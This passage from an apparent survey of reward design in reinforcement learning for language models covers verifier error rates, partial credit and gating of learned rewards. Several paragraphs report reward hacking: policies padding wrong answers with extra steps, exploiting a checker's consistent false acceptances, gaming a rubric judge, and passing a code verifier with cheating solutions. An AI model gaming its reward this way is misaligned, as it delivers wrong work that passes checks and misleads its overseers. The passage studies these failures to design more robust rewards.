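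Agrawal and colleagues also prove that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if every credit in a group is increased by the same amount or scaled by the same factor. This doesn't rule out padding. In a wrong solution with three steps that score 0.8 each, the first step gets a credit of 2.4, but in one with ten steps that score only 0.4 each, the first step gets 4. When the researchers trained on step scores alone, high-scoring wrong answers did tend to be longer and have more steps.

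For some tasks, the verifier itself can rank failed attempts. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a model to write programs with machine-checkable proofs. The model earns partial credit for each proof obligation (a statement the program has to satisfy) that the checker confirms. It solved 93.5% of code generation tasks with partial credit and 71.0% when only a complete proof earned a reward. On annotation repair, the gap was only 1.5 points. This kind of partial credit avoids a learned model's biases, but it requires a problem that divides into separately checkable parts.

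### When the verifier is wrong

All of these designs trust the verifier to separate right from wrong. Tao and colleagues measured how often different scorers do this correctly, using 750 responses to the HardVerify-Math problems:

| Scorer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| math_reward, a strict rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| math_verify, as a standalone library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
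| math_verify, as included in the verl training software | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many correct ones, often for trivial reasons. One rejected a correct list of numbers because the numbers were in a different order. The reward model recognizes more correct answers, but only by also accepting many wrong ones. With the threshold at 7, it accepts more wrong answers and rejects more correct ones than the best checker.

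HERO only partly corrects false rejections by the checker. With the narrow band, a correct answer that the checker rejects gets a reward of at most 0.05, so if the checker accepts other answers in the group, the update normally makes the rejected one less likely. The reward model can make it more likely only when the checker has rejected the whole group.

Random errors may matter less than these figures suggest. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short programming exercises and reversed every test result in a random share of groups. Reversing a group's results flips the sign of its advantages, so if this happens with probability *p*, the expected advantages are 1 − 2*p* times the correct ones, or 60% of them when *p* is 0.2. With 20% of groups reversed, the model scored within 1 point of the 0.890 it reached with error-free tests,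 though the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Performance dropped substantially when 40% of groups were reversed.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. As long as a verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, its errors slow learning but don't change the final result. Even the checker that accepts 10.1% of correct answers and 0.3% of wrong ones would meet that condition.

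However, real verifiers make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a policy can adapt to them. If a checker always rejects a certain way of writing an answer, the policy can switch to a form it accepts, which does little harm. It is more harmful for a checker to always accept a certain kind of wrong answer, because the policy can learn to produce it. Plesner and colleagues didn't simulate such consistent mistakes. When they replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30B model and to 0.704 with a 4B model.

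*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same danger for judges that grade medical answers against a list of criteria. A policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge improved on an independent health benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained with a stronger judge was still improving at the end. Even so, a reference panel found that 15% to 21% of the credit the stronger judge newly awarded during training was wrong in medicine, and 19% to 28% in science.

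### Gating style and reasoning

A learned score can sometimes catch what the verifier misses. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies correctness by a score for how closely a response resembles human work, so a response needs both to earn a high reward. On bug fixing, this worked about as well as adding the two rewards, but it worked much better on a coding task where the policy could easily cheat the verifier. The cheating solutions passed the verifier but didn't look like human work, so multiplying gave them almost no reward, while adding still rewarded them for passing.

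Correctness can also come first without strict gating. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the reasoning in each group's responses. The researchers standardized the scores within the group and added them to the correctness and format rewards with a weight of 0.1. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the responses have the same format reward, every correct answer then ranks above every wrong one in groups smaller than 50, by the same arithmetic as for GDPO's weights.

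A gate may be unnecessary if the second reward is reliable. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to choose chess moves and explain them in a fixed format, so that a program could check each claim in the explanation against a chess engine. The reward for accurate claims was added to the reward for the move, without a gate. The table compares this combined reward with a reward for the move and format alone. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chose the move that its analysis rated highest.

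| Model | Reward | Best move chosen | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Move | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Move and reasoning | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Move | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Move and reasoning | 54.5% | 98.5% |

The added reward made the reasoning far more consistent without reducing accuracy, and a smaller experiment on GSM8K gave a similar result. Both models' consistency had been above 96% before reinforcement learning, so rewarding only the move had made their reasoning much less consistent. A gate would have withheld the reasoning reward whenever a sound analysis ended in the wrong move, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether that would help or hurt.
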